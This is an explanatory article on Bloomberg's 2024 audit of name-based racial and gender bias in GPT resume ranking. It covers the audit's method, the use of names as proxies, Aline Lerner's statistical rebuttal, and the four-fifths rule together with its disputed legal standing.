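# Leon Yin's audit of GPT resume ranking: its methods and the debate over their validity

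## What Bloomberg tested and what it reported

In March 2024 three Bloomberg journalists, Leon Yin, Davey Alba and Leonardo Nicoletti, published a test of whether GPT, the family of large language models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, ranks job applicants differently depending on their names. They asked the models to rank eight near-identical resumes at a time, each with a name typical of a different racial and gender group. Over about a thousand repetitions per job, some groups' names came first more often than others, and the leading group depended on the job. The story ran under the headline "OpenAI's GPT Is a Recruiter's Dream Tool. Tests Show There's Racial Bias". Aline Lerner's *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis*, published soon afterward for the interview-practice company interviewing.io, attributed much of the pattern to noise.

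The reporters ran the test because recruiters had begun to use tools built on GPT. In *Uncovering bias in two leading AI systems*, its winning entry for the Online Journalism Awards, Bloomberg explained that months after publishing an investigation of the image generator Stable Diffusion, the reporters noticed a "cottage industry" of services that helped recruiters interview and screen candidates with AI chatbots. GPT powered some of these services. The Business of Fashion, covering the audit that month, cited a January survey in which nearly one in four organisations used some form of AI in human resources. The investigation took five months. According to Bryn Mawr College's *Ethics in Data Science*, the notice for one of his talks on the project, Yin started in news at The Markup, a non-profit newsroom that covers the technology industry, and writes a practitioner's guide to auditing algorithms.

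The design, a correspondence audit, comes from labour economics. Researchers submit matched applications that differ only in a cue such as the name, then compare the outcomes. In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered over 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious resumes. They randomly gave half the resumes distinctively White names and half distinctively African-American names. Applicants with White names had to send about 10 resumes to get one callback, compared with about 15 for applicants with African-American names. Because the names were assigned at random, resume quality could not explain the gap.

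Chi Hack Night's *Auditing OpenAI's GPT for hiring bias*, the announcement of another talk by Yin, describes the Bloomberg project as a reproduction of "a classic hiring discrimination study" but doesn't name the study. Lippens (2023), in *Computer says 'no'*, had already tried the method on a chatbot, instructing ChatGPT to rate fictitious applicants whose profiles differed only in their names. Bloomberg asked for a ranking instead of ratings, which affects how its figures can be interpreted.

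### One trial, step by step

For each job, the reporters took one real advertisement from a Fortune 500 company and had GPT-4 write eight resumes for the position. They then edited the resumes so that all eight showed the same educational background, years of experience and last job title. They also removed years of education, career objectives and personal statements. Lerner quotes this part of Bloomberg's method word for word.

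In each trial, the reporters asked the model to rank eight resumes in a single request. They randomly assigned each resume a name from a different demographic group, with separate groups for Black, White, Hispanic and Asian men and women. They drew the names from a pool of 800, with 100 per group, which they had derived from North Carolina voter records and US Census data. Each name was demographically distinct, meaning that the people who have it are mostly of one race or ethnicity and one gender. The reporters shuffled the resumes and sent them to the model with the job description. Their main measure was which candidate the model ranked first.

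The prompt was short, at least in the version used by *GenderBench* (Pikuliak, 2025), a later suite of tests for gender bias that reuses Bloomberg's advertisements, resumes and names. The documentation for *HiringBloomberg*, the part of the suite that uses this material, gives a full prompt. It first tells the model that it is an HR assistance bot, then supplies the job title and description and asks for a ranking of the resumes, with only names in the reply. The documentation credits Bloomberg with the data but does not specify whether the prompt's wording is also Bloomberg's.

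Assigning the names at random keeps leftover differences between the resumes from being mistaken for bias. The eight edited resumes are only nearly identical, and the model may rank one higher because of a phrase or skill that no editor noticed. If that resume always had a Hispanic man's name, the model would appear to favor Hispanic men. With random assignment, each group's names appear on each resume about 125 times in 1,000 trials, so the advantage is spread evenly. For the same reason, although GPT-4 wrote the resumes it ranked, any tendency to favor its own writing could not help one group more than another.

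Shuffling also controls for the position effect, a model's tendency to favour a candidate because of their place in the list. A model that favours whichever candidate comes first will still do so in every trial. But over a thousand shuffled lists, each group comes first about as often as any other, so the effect cannot be mistaken for a racial preference.

Both devices spread the effects of position and resume quality across the groups but don't remove them. If a model always put the first-listed resume on top, every group would win about one trial in eight, and the audit would find no name effect, even if names influenced the model in another setting. The same would happen if one of the eight resumes were plainly the best and always won. Position effects and differences in quality therefore tend to hide a name effect in this design. The reporters gave names as much room to matter as they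 could by making the resumes very similar, so the audit is close to a test of how the model breaks ties.

Bloomberg ran the test for four jobs: HR specialist, software engineer, retail manager and financial analyst. (ZDNET's *4 ways AI is contributing to bias in the workplace* gives two of the titles more exactly, as HR business partner and senior software engineer.) It used GPT-3.5, which was more widely used at the time, and the newer GPT-4, which OpenAI had promoted as less biased. It ran about 1,000 trials for each job and model, or roughly 8,000 rankings in total. GPT-3.5 ranked the same eight resumes about 1,000 times for each job, under changing names, rather than ranking 1,000 resumes, as ZDNET writes at one point.

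### What the rankings showed

The main figure is the top-rank share, the percentage of trials in which a group's resume comes first. If group had no effect on the ranking, each of the eight groups would have a share of 12.5%, with some variation due to chance.

The widest gap reported in the press was for the financial analyst job under GPT-3.5. Names distinct to Asian women came first in 17.2% of trials and names distinct to Black men in 7.6%, where equal treatment would give each group 12.5%. Business Insider reported these figures on 8 March 2024, according to a summary of its article, Best of AI's *ChatGPT isn't free of racial bias in job hiring* (2024). They are consistent with the statement in Bloomberg's award entry that Asian women came first more than twice as often as Black men. ZDNET adds that Asian men's and women's names together took 32% of first places, against an expected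 25%. Subtracting the women's share leaves about 15% for Asian men, so they also came first more often than expected, though less often than Asian women.

The gaps were smaller for the software engineer job. GPT ranked names distinct to Black women first 11% of the time, which Bloomberg described as 36% less often than the best-performing group. Taken literally, this puts the leading group at about 17%. If the reporters meant that the leading group came first 36% more often than Black women, its share was about 15%. Lerner argues that the software engineer results are consistent with chance.

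For the HR job, GPT ranked names distinct to Hispanic women first nearly twice as often as the names of any of the four groups of men. It seldom put a man's name first for the HR or the retail position, both in occupations that women have historically dominated. Bloomberg concluded that GPT did not consistently disfavour any one group and that the direction of the bias depended on the job posting.

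The differences between jobs look more like an association between kinds of names and kinds of work than a uniform bias against Black applicants, which would have lowered their share by a similar amount in every job. The reporters read the HR result this way when they wrote that it adhered to stereotypes. A company that tests a model on one vacancy therefore learns little about how it will rank applicants for the next. An average over all four jobs could also come out close to even while the results for each job were lopsided.

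Bloomberg reported disparities in every combination of job and model except retail managers under GPT-4. FlowingData's *Racial bias in OpenAI GPT resume rankings* (2024) quotes Bloomberg's judgment that the disparities under GPT-3.5 were large enough to fail benchmarks for employment discrimination.

Some retellings changed the measure. ZDNET wrote that GPT-3.5 most often ranked Black Americans at the bottom for the analyst job, but Bloomberg's award entry and the passages Lerner quotes concern how often each group ranked first. A group that rarely ranks first does not necessarily rank last often. The shares of first places also add up to 100%, so a gain for one group means a loss for the others, and a top-rank share cannot distinguish favour towards Asian women from disfavour towards everyone else. This problem did not arise in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study because an employer could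 call back all of the applicants or none of them, whereas the model in Bloomberg's test had to rank someone first even if there was no reason to prefer anyone.

### How far the set-up reaches

The reporters called their test a simplified version of a typical HR workflow. It covered four jobs, a small sample of the labour market, and used only one advertisement for each. The data therefore cannot separate the effect of the occupation from that of the advertisement's wording, and a different company's advertisement for a financial analyst might have produced a different order. The test used eight resumes per job, or 32 in all. GenderBench's documentation lists the small number of occupations and resumes among the limitations of its own test, which uses the same materials. Running a thousand trials per job makes the estimate more precise for these resumes and advertisements, but does not show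 how the model would treat others.

The resumes' nearly equal qualifications are a limitation as well as a strength. Real applicants differ in experience and schooling, and where they differ a lot, the name may have little effect on the ranking. The audit shows what happened when qualifications were nearly equal, but it doesn't estimate how many hiring decisions a name would change in an ordinary pool of applicants. First place is also a strict criterion for a screening tool, since a recruiter may well interview the top three.

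The reporters sent a bare request to OpenAI's models and did not examine any commercial hiring product, although the market for such products prompted their investigation. OpenAI told Bloomberg that results from out-of-the-box models might not reflect how customers use them, and that businesses could remove names from resumes before giving them to a model, ZDNET reported. The first point is a fair objection to any claim about a particular vendor, which may add its own instructions or score candidates one at a time, but it does not contradict the rankings. The advice to remove names helps only the businesses that follow it, which is a reason to publish tests like this one.

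### What outsiders can check

Bloomberg published its data and code in a repository, *Analyzing OpenAI's GPT for Racial and Gender Bias* (2024). Yin had argued for this openness before he joined Bloomberg. In *Unlocking the Secrets of Algorithms*, an interview republished by the Global Investigative Journalism Network, he compared it to posting the documents behind a traditional story, so that readers can see how the reporters reached their conclusions and draw their own.

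The repository has four notebooks (files that combine code with its results), which should be run in order. The first derives the names from the voter and census records. The second sends the resumes to OpenAI's models and collects the rankings, and the third analyses those rankings for name-based discrimination. The fourth uses a separate OpenAI model to convert the names into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and plots them in two dimensions to show which names lie close together.

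Bloomberg published the code with the lists of names, the edited resumes and their job descriptions, and the raw rankings, sorted by model, job and date of collection. It also included a file of aggregated results by demographic group. Anyone can recompute the shares from these files without paying for new requests, and Lerner's rebuttal uses Bloomberg's published numbers in this way. Readers who think first place is too narrow a measure can use the raw rankings to try another.

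Generating new rankings requires a funded OpenAI account and models that OpenAI still serves. Bloomberg's repository description identifies the models as gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4, without giving the dated version of either. Such short names can refer to a dated version, and the collection dates narrow down which one Bloomberg used but do not settle it. The most likely versions are no longer available. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for many older models, including gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 and gpt-4-0613, according to *Deprecation notice*, a thread on the company's developer forum. OpenAI defines a shutdown as the point at which a model stops accepting requests through the standard interface.

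Outsiders can still test a current model with Bloomberg's resumes and names, as Pikuliak did with twelve models in 2025, but the results apply only to the model tested, and newer models may behave very differently. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), which used its own resumes and a yes-or-no callback decision, found that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White over Black names, while models released from July 2024 on showed either no significant gap or a gap favouring Black names. A new test that found no gap would therefore not show that Bloomberg's 2024 figures were wrong.

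## Names as stand-ins for race and gender

Bloomberg's reporters called the names in their test "proxies for race and gender", in a passage Lerner quotes. The meaning of the rankings therefore depends on how the reporters chose the names and what a name suggests besides race and gender.

### How the reporters built the list

North Carolina asks voters for their race when they register, so its voter file links millions of names to self-reported race. Rosenman, Olivella and Imai (2022), in *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and last names*, counted 6.7 million registered voters in North Carolina, about nine in ten of whom had stated a race. The US census publishes the racial make-up of common surnames but has no comparable list for first names. Bloomberg's repository includes a file of the most common surnames in the 2010 census, so the first names presumably come from the voter file.

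Researchers judge whether a name is distinct to a group by the share of people with that name who belong to the group. In the 2010 census, 83% of people named Singh, a surname on Bloomberg's list, were Asian, 4% White, 4% Black and 3% Hispanic, and 6% belonged to other groups. Singh would count as distinctly Asian with a minimum share of 80%, but not 90%. The share also depends on the records used. Rosenman and colleagues pooled the voter files of six Southern states, including North Carolina, and found 5,945 voters named Singh. Only 50% of them counted as Asian and 33% as "Other", so the name would fall short of both minimums.

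Bloomberg's description of the repository calls the names "statistically-derived" but gives no cut-off. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) required a share of 90% for White, Asian and Hispanic first names and 80% for Black ones. It accepted 45% for Black surnames because hardly any common surname belongs mainly to Black Americans. *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) found that only nine of the 1,000 most frequent surnames in the 2000 census were majority Black, with another 15 between 40% and 50%. Bloomberg used about 20 surnames for its Black applicants. If they all came from its census file, and the 2010 figures resemble those for 2000, roughly half of those surnames belong mostly to people who are not Black.

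A first name can make up for a surname that only weakly indicates race. Suppose that 84% of people with a given first name are Black, as with Latoya in New York birth records, and 45% of people with a given surname are. Black people make up about 13% of the US population, so even the surname raises the odds considerably. If first names and surnames are independent both among Black people and among everyone else, the combined odds are the product of the two names' odds divided by the population odds: (0.84/0.16) × (0.45/0.55) ÷ (0.13/0.87), or about 29 to 1. Around 97% of people with the full name would then be Black.

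### What OpenAI's embeddings show about the names

On 14 March 2024, within days of Bloomberg's story, the sociologist Neal Caren, in *Measuring Bias in LLMs, Variant II* (2024), reused the list. It held 800 different full names but only 20 surnames for each racial group, so each surname appeared about ten times on average. (This repetition also affects how certain the audit's percentages are, since a quirk of one surname can touch ten names.)

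Caren redrew Bloomberg's map of the names' embeddings, using the reporters' embedding model and two newer ones from OpenAI. In all three maps, the names clustered by race with very few outliers. They separated much less by gender, and Caren suspected that the surnames, which don't indicate gender, caused most of the pattern.

He then trained a simple classifier to predict race from the embeddings, using 640 names for training and 160 for testing. It labelled 99% of the test names correctly with the older embedding model and 100% with each of the two newer ones. Caren himself gave these scores little weight. There are so few surnames that almost every test name shares one with names in the training set, so the classifier could label one Singleton as Black simply because the training set contained another. A fairer test would use only surnames that don't appear in the training set. The maps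 are better evidence because the method that draws them doesn't use racial labels, yet it still placed different surnames from the same racial group close together.

OpenAI's embedding models therefore represent these names in a way that correlates with race. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which did the ranking, are separate models, but they very likely contain the same information. That does not establish that their output depends on it. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested whether models that associate names with status also use that association in decisions. It used Chilean surnames, some of which belong to a recognisable elite. When told to divide 100 points among levels of social status, seven of eight models gave elite surnames significantly more high-status points than common ones. When the same models scored matched candidates for jobs, fellowships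 and other places, the surname made almost no difference to most models' scores. The models with the strongest associations did not reliably show the largest effects on decisions, although eight models are too few to settle how the two are related.

Caren's clusters thus make a name effect possible without showing that one occurred. For that, the evidence has to come from the ranking trials.

### Class, age and foreignness

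Random assignment identifies the effect of a name, but a name can suggest more than race and gender. Elder and Hayes (2023), in *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, collected ratings of 336 first names on 26 social and personal characteristics. The ratings varied widely even among names of the same race and gender. A gap between two groups of names could therefore reflect something other than race.

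Social class is the best-documented alternative explanation for effects attributed to the race a name suggests. Gaddis compared the names DaQuan and Jabari using New York birth records, in which about 92% of the children with either name have Black mothers. Of the mothers who chose DaQuan, 12.8% had any college education, against 56.8% of those who chose Jabari. He then asked 7,881 people which race they associated with various names. They identified Black names as Black about 92% of the time when the names were typical of the least-educated mothers and about 60% of the time when they were typical of the most-educated, so the names that signaled race most clearly were also the ones most tied to low education.

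Crabtree and colleagues asked about class directly, in surveys of 11,530 people. Respondents rated people with White and Asian names highest for education and income, followed by those with Black names and then Hispanic names. Landgrave and Weller (2021), in *Do Name-Based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence?*, found that names changed perceptions of minority, socioeconomic and migrant status together. In their experiment with US state legislators, reply rates differed for names that suggested low status, even within a racial category. First names also go in and out of fashion, so they roughly indicate age.

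Bertrand and Mullainathan, however, found little evidence that employers in their experiment inferred class from the names. This finding is only a partial defense of Bloomberg's audit, since a language model may not draw the same inferences as a Boston employer. Bloomberg's use of matched resumes is a better defense, because it leaves less about class or age to infer from the name. Crabtree and colleagues found that the gap in perceived class between Black and White names became much smaller when respondents learned that the person had an Ivy League degree, though respondents still placed Black names lower.

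The results across jobs also suggest that class is not the whole explanation. The order in those surveys fits the financial analyst result, where Asian women's names ranked first most often and Black men's least often. It does not fit the HR result, where Hispanic women's names did best, even though respondents had rated Hispanic names lowest for education and income. A preference for prosperous-sounding names alone would not produce both results, but a mixture of class, race and gender associations that varies by job could. The audit cannot separate these associations.

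### Whose names, and from where

Most Black Americans do not have a distinctively Black name. Gaddis reports that only 18.9% of Black children born in New York State from 1994 to 2012 received a first name that Black mothers chose more often than White mothers did. Both groups of mothers often chose names such as Anthony, Joshua and Kayla. The audit is therefore little guide to how the model would treat a Black applicant called Joshua, whose first name would give it hardly any cue to race, and its percentages are not averages for all Black applicants. The only good answer to this objection is to limit the claim to applicants whose names do carry the cue.

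The regional objection is weaker than it looks because the choice of names depends on the racial make-up of each name's bearers, which can be similar in two places with very different populations. North Carolina's population does differ from the country's, with relatively few Hispanic and Asian voters (3.0% and 1.4% of those registered). But when Rosenman and colleagues compared surnames in their six-state files with the national census, the correlations were 95% or higher for White, Black, Hispanic and Asian shares, despite exceptions such as Singh.

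The comparison covers only surnames, because there is no census list of first names to check the others against. Vietnamese and Indian Americans also make up a larger share of the Asian population in the South than in the country as a whole, so first names from North Carolina may represent "Asian" applicants unevenly. The state still has more than 90,000 Asian voters (1.4% of 6.7 million) from whom to draw first names.

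### Names as strings of text

The way language models process text raises an objection to name-based audits that older correspondence audits never faced. Before a model processes a text, software called a tokenizer splits it into pieces called tokens. A common name such as Emily may form one token, while Emilee takes two. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) examined how 12 tokenizers split 7,469 fairly common first names. Of the names associated with White people, 47.2% formed a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 17.6% of those associated with Black people. Frequency and length explained part of the difference, but after adjustment for both, Black- and Hispanic-associated names still had less than half the odds of White-associated names of forming a single token.

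A difference between Black and White names might then come partly from how names are split into tokens. To test this, Nayeem and Rafiei paired single-token names with split names from the same racial and gender group, matched on frequency and length. In three small open models given a hiring prompt, the single-token names were more strongly associated on average with words for competence halfway through the computation. This hiring gap had reversed by the output stage, so the result does not show that applicants with split names ultimately fare worse.

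Bloomberg's figures also fit poorly with a simple token effect. The tokenizer splits a name the same way for every job, so a general penalty for split names should lower the rankings of the same groups each time. But the top-ranked group varied by job, and Hispanic women's names ranked highest for the HR job even though Hispanic-associated names tend to be split more often. Token effects may widen or narrow the gaps, but the model must also associate names with occupations.

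### Does it matter why a name loses?

The reason a model penalizes a name makes little difference to the applicant. If a model ranks a woman lower because she is called Latoya, she loses the interview whether the model associates the name with race, with poverty or with an awkward string of tokens. Hiding names from the model, as OpenAI suggested, would remove the effect in each case. *What's in a Name?* (2024), an audit of GPT-4 and other models on questions such as how to negotiate for a car, also describes its findings in terms of names, reporting that the models' advice disadvantages names commonly associated with racial minorities and women.

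Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but does not list names. Onwuachi-Willig and Barnes (2005) addressed this problem in *By Any Other Name?*, a response to Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment. They argue that race is partly a social category, which people assign to one another by cues such as names and voices. An employer who rejects Jamal's resume because the name sounds Black has therefore acted on race, they argue, even if Jamal is White. (In the New York records, about one in five Jamals does not have a Black mother.) They propose letting applicants sue if an employer regarded them as Black, just as disability law protects people whom an employer wrongly "regards as" disabled.

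This was a proposal to change how courts read the statute. Onwuachi-Willig and Barnes acknowledge that federal courts had ruled on the question in very few cases, and had held that Title VII offers no remedy for discrimination based on a factor that merely correlates with race. A later law review article, *Categorically Black, White, or Wrong*, criticises courts that have also rejected claims from people whose employer mistook them for members of another group, such as a Christian taken for a Muslim.

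Both difficulties concern claims that an employer treated someone differently because of race. Adverse impact claims instead concern neutral-looking practices that burden one group much more than others without a business need. Such a claim can succeed even if nobody associated the names with race, provided that the people who lose out because of their names belong disproportionately to a protected group. Bloomberg's audit fits this kind of claim better, because it measures outcomes and offers no direct evidence of why the model ranked resumes as it did.

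### Names compared with other cues

If race itself drove a model's behaviour, different cues to the same race should produce similar results. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues tested this in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), using 14.8 million prompts to three models, including GPT-5.2. They studied the users of a model, not job applicants. Each prompt asked for advice on health, pay or the law, and the researchers varied what it revealed about the user through first names, African American dialect, earlier conversations with the model, and explicit labels such as "Black male".

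The choice of cue often changed the conclusion. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two cues produced racial gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. An audit using a single cue would have disagreed with most cues about the direction of the racial gap about a third of the time. Changing the cue but not the race altered the models' answers more than changing the race but not the cue.

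Names did fairly well in the comparison. They rarely shifted answers in the opposite direction from the majority of cues, and three lists of names with little overlap produced nearly identical shifts. This is somewhat reassuring that Bloomberg's results do not depend on its particular choice of first names, although advising a user is a very different task from ranking eight resumes. Dialect conflicted with the other cues most often, but few resumes are written in dialect or include past conversations with a chatbot. Recruiters do see other cues, such as a historically Black university or membership of an ethnic professional association. Bloomberg did not vary these, and an audit that changed them instead of the names could find gaps of a different size or in the opposite direction.

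## The four-fifths rule and the dispute over chance

US agencies have long used the four-fifths rule to decide when a gap between groups is large enough to support a claim of adverse impact. Bloomberg probably had this rule in mind when it wrote that GPT-3.5's disparities would fail benchmarks for employment discrimination. Lerner instead asked whether chance could explain the gaps, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Both calculations could be correct, because with eight groups and 1,000 trials, a model that ignores names will break the four-fifths rule by chance more often than not.

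### The rule and its provisos

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal agencies adopted the rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (EEOC, 1978). The agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the most-selected group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. For the financial analyst job under GPT-3.5, the impact ratio for Black men's names against Asian women's is 7.6 / 17.2 = 0.44, far below 0.8.

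Under the same paragraph of the guidelines, a smaller gap may still count as adverse impact if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may also consider results from a longer period or from the same procedure used elsewhere. The guidelines therefore already allowed for Lerner's objection.

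Courts also consider sample size. Constangy's *Woefully thin statistics doom adverse impact claim* describes a case in which a judge rejected a man's claim that a promotion process disadvantaged men, partly because his sample was too small.

### Is first place a selection?

The guidelines concern hiring, promotion and similar decisions. Bloomberg's model only produced rankings, so someone has to decide which ranks count as selected. Treating first place as selection is reasonable if the recruiter contacts one person. If the recruiter interviews the top three, the average selection rate rises from 12.5% to 37.5%, and the impact ratio could be quite different. A later audit by Gaebler and colleagues found that the ratio does change with the cut-off. If the recruiter interviews all eight applicants, the impact ratio is 1 however biased the ranking is.

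The ratio also depends on whether one counts successes or failures. Black men's names missed first place in 92.4% of the analyst trials and Asian women's in 82.8%, which gives a ratio of 0.90 instead of 0.44. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) point out this asymmetry in the version of the rule that computer scientists use. They also object that this version often compares a minority with the majority group, whereas the guidelines compare each group with the one that has the highest rate. The difference matters here because Asian women had the highest rate for the analyst job.

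### A screening guideline, not the legal test

Watkins and colleagues mainly argue that the rule does not define disparate impact, the legal doctrine behind adverse impact claims. Regulators with limited resources use it to decide which employers to look at more closely. Watkins and colleagues argue that in court, breaking the rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact, and judges give more weight to significance tests.

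Statistics are also only the first stage of a case. The worker must show that a particular employment practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less adverse impact.

Bloomberg assigned names at random, which provides good evidence of causation for a model given a bare prompt, but not for any employer's practice. On job-relatedness, Lerner's experiment is more useful than her rebuttal. She had GPT-4 score several thousand LinkedIn profiles of engineers whose performance in technical interviews her company knew. Given one engineer who had passed and one who had failed, the model would score the one who had passed higher only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An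 employer relying on such scores would struggle to show that they measured ability, although her sample consisted of people who had chosen to practise on one platform.

The rule's standing was uncertain in late 2026. Justice Department lawyers concluded in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, dated 9 June 2026, that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent. They wanted courts to presume that selection procedures are job-related, but acknowledged that the guidelines were still in effect. Former EEOC leaders replied that the opinion relied heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice had joined, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*.

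The EEOC then planned to rescind the guidelines through a final rule projected for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, as the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July. By October the proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but no final rule appears to have followed by early December. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026) explains that the Office of Personnel Management had already removed references to the guidelines from federal hiring regulations, effective 31 July.

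Disparate-impact liability would remain in Title VII after rescission because Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) explained how these requirements might apply to automated tools, and Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the agency when it issued that document, still defends the approach. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she argues that existing civil rights law is one of the few available means of holding employers to account for automated screening. If the guidelines are rescinded, the four-fifths rule will lose its main official source, but courts will still need a way to judge whether a disparity is real.

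### Lerner's reanalysis

In April 2024 Lerner took Bloomberg's published counts and ran a chi-squared test on each of the eight combinations of job and model. The test compares the number of first places each group received with the number expected from an indifferent model:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Here O is a group's observed number of first places, E is the expected number (125 in 1,000 trials), and the sum runs over all eight groups. An indifferent model produces a value above 14.07 only 5% of the time. The p-value is the probability that such a model would produce counts at least as uneven as those observed, and by convention researchers call a result significant if it is below 0.05. Lerner's p-values were:

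| Job | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analyst | 0.0000 | 0.2034 |
| HR specialist | 0.0000 | 0.0617 |
| Software engineer | 0.4736 | 0.1658 |
| Retail manager | 0.2229 | 0.6654 |

Two of the eight results are significant, both for GPT-3.5. The shares reported in the press are enough to check the analyst result. Black men's names ranked first 76 times and Asian women's 172 times, so these two groups alone contribute 19.2 + 17.7 = 36.9 to the total, far above the 14.07 needed for significance.

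Lerner nonetheless says in her headline that "ChatGPT isn't racist", and she writes near the start that Bloomberg's data contain no evidence of racial bias. Her table contradicts this for GPT-3.5. It supports the narrower claim that chance could plausibly explain the gaps in the other six combinations.

Even there, failing to detect bias doesn't show that there is none. Suppose a model put one group first only four-fifths as often as each of the other seven, or 10.3% of the time against 12.8% for each of the others. With 1,000 trials, Lerner's test would detect this less than a third of the time. She concedes in a footnote that a sample of 10,000 might reveal bias, but adds that the existing data rule out extreme bias. GPT-4's four p-values, combined by Fisher's standard method, give about 0.11, which isn't significant but doesn't rule out bias.

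Her test also does not account for which groups gain and which lose. Bloomberg had reported that GPT seldom put men's names first for the retail job. Lerner's p-value of 0.2229 for GPT-3.5 corresponds to a χ² of about 9.4. If all of that unevenness came from a difference between men's and women's names, a test comparing only the two sexes would give a p-value of about 0.002. The counts would show whether all of it came from that difference.

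The same footnote compares GPT with human recruiters. Lerner cites a large field experiment in which resumes with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to get a callback, and calculates a drop of only 1.5 points in Bloomberg's data. Her figure matches the experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) puts the callback rates in that experiment at 23–25%. The recruiters' drop of 2.1 points from 25% is a relative fall of about 8%, while GPT's drop of 1.5 points from an equal share of 12.5% is a fall of 12%, so GPT did worse by that measure. The comparison also varies by job, since Black men's names fell 4.9 points short of an equal share in the analyst trials.

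### How often chance breaks the rule

The four-fifths rule compares the lowest group with the highest, so chance differences alone can break it. Suppose a model picks its first choice at random from eight groups. Over 1,000 trials, each group would get 125 first places on average, with a standard deviation of about 10.5. The highest group in a run would average about 141 and the lowest about 109, a ratio of 0.77. By a normal approximation, the ratio would fall below 0.8, breaking the rule, in about 65% of runs.

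The result depends heavily on the number of groups, the number of trials and the definition of selection. The same calculation for other designs gives:

| Design | Typical lowest-to-highest ratio | Runs below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight groups, first place, 1,000 trials | 0.77 | about 65% |
| Four racial groups, first place, 1,000 trials | 0.88 | about 6% |
| Eight groups, top three places, 1,000 trials | 0.88 | under 1% |
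| Eight groups, first place, 10,000 trials | 0.92 | almost none |

Bloomberg's main measure is therefore an unusually noisy way to apply the rule. Under the guidelines, employers should keep records by sex and by race or ethnicity, but they need not use the eight combined groups. Merging men and women would make false alarms much rarer, but it could hide a bias that affects only Black men or only Hispanic women.

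Psychologists had long known about this weakness. *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* used simulations to show that the rule often signals adverse impact where no underlying difference exists, and that adding a significance test removes many of these false alarms. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, a test of bias in AI agents, found a related mistake in their earlier draft. They had divided the spread of scores across six groups by the difference between two repeated runs, and had interpreted the resulting ratio of 2.4 as substantial bias. They then proved that chance alone produces a ratio of about 2.25 for six groups and about 2.5 for eight.

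This largely explains how Bloomberg could report bias in seven of eight combinations when Lerner found it in two. If Bloomberg used the four-fifths rule throughout, as its mention of benchmarks suggests, it would have flagged many differences that were within the range of chance. Bloomberg reported bias in five of the six combinations where Lerner found no significant gap. If the models were unbiased, at least five of those six would still fail the rule about a third of the time. The one combination where Bloomberg reported no bias, retail managers under GPT-4, also had the highest p-value in Lerner's analysis.

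### The software engineer figures

The software engineer p-values in Lerner's rebuttal do not fit a literal reading of Bloomberg's "36% less", which puts the best group's share at about 17.2%, compared with 11% for Black women's names. In 1,000 trials, those shares would give a χ² of at least 20.7, even if the other six groups had equal shares. The p-value would then be at most about 0.004, but Lerner reports 0.47 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for GPT-4.

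If Bloomberg instead meant 36% more often, with the best group at about 15%, the lowest possible χ² is about 6.9, and both of Lerner's p-values are possible because the 11% is rounded. This is the simplest way to reconcile the two accounts. The literal reading could match her figure for GPT-3.5 only if Bloomberg had at most about 320 usable trials for the job. The 11% is unremarkable by itself, since the least-chosen of eight groups would get about that share if the model chose among them at random.

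Lerner also gives two different p-values for software engineers under GPT-4, 0.2442 in her detailed example and 0.1658 in her summary table, without explaining the difference. The two figures must come from different counts or different calculations, but neither is significant, so the discrepancy doesn't change her conclusion.

This can be cleared up without a new experiment, because Bloomberg's file of aggregated results should show how many trials each test included, how often each group came first and which p-value is right. Lerner wrote that before publishing she had asked Bloomberg to clarify its findings, and she promised to retract her criticism if it had used another method of significance testing. In April 2026, her post still included no answer from Bloomberg.

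### Repeated names

The chi-squared test treats the trials as independent. That assumption is reasonable if names have no effect at all, because the reporters reassigned the names for each trial. A significant result is therefore good evidence that names affected the rankings. It is harder to tell whether the effect comes from the group or from a few particular names.

Each full name appears about ten times in 1,000 trials. With only about 20 surnames per racial group, a typical surname appears around 50 times with men's first names and 50 with women's. Fifty appearances of one surname provide less information about the group than 50 different surnames would.

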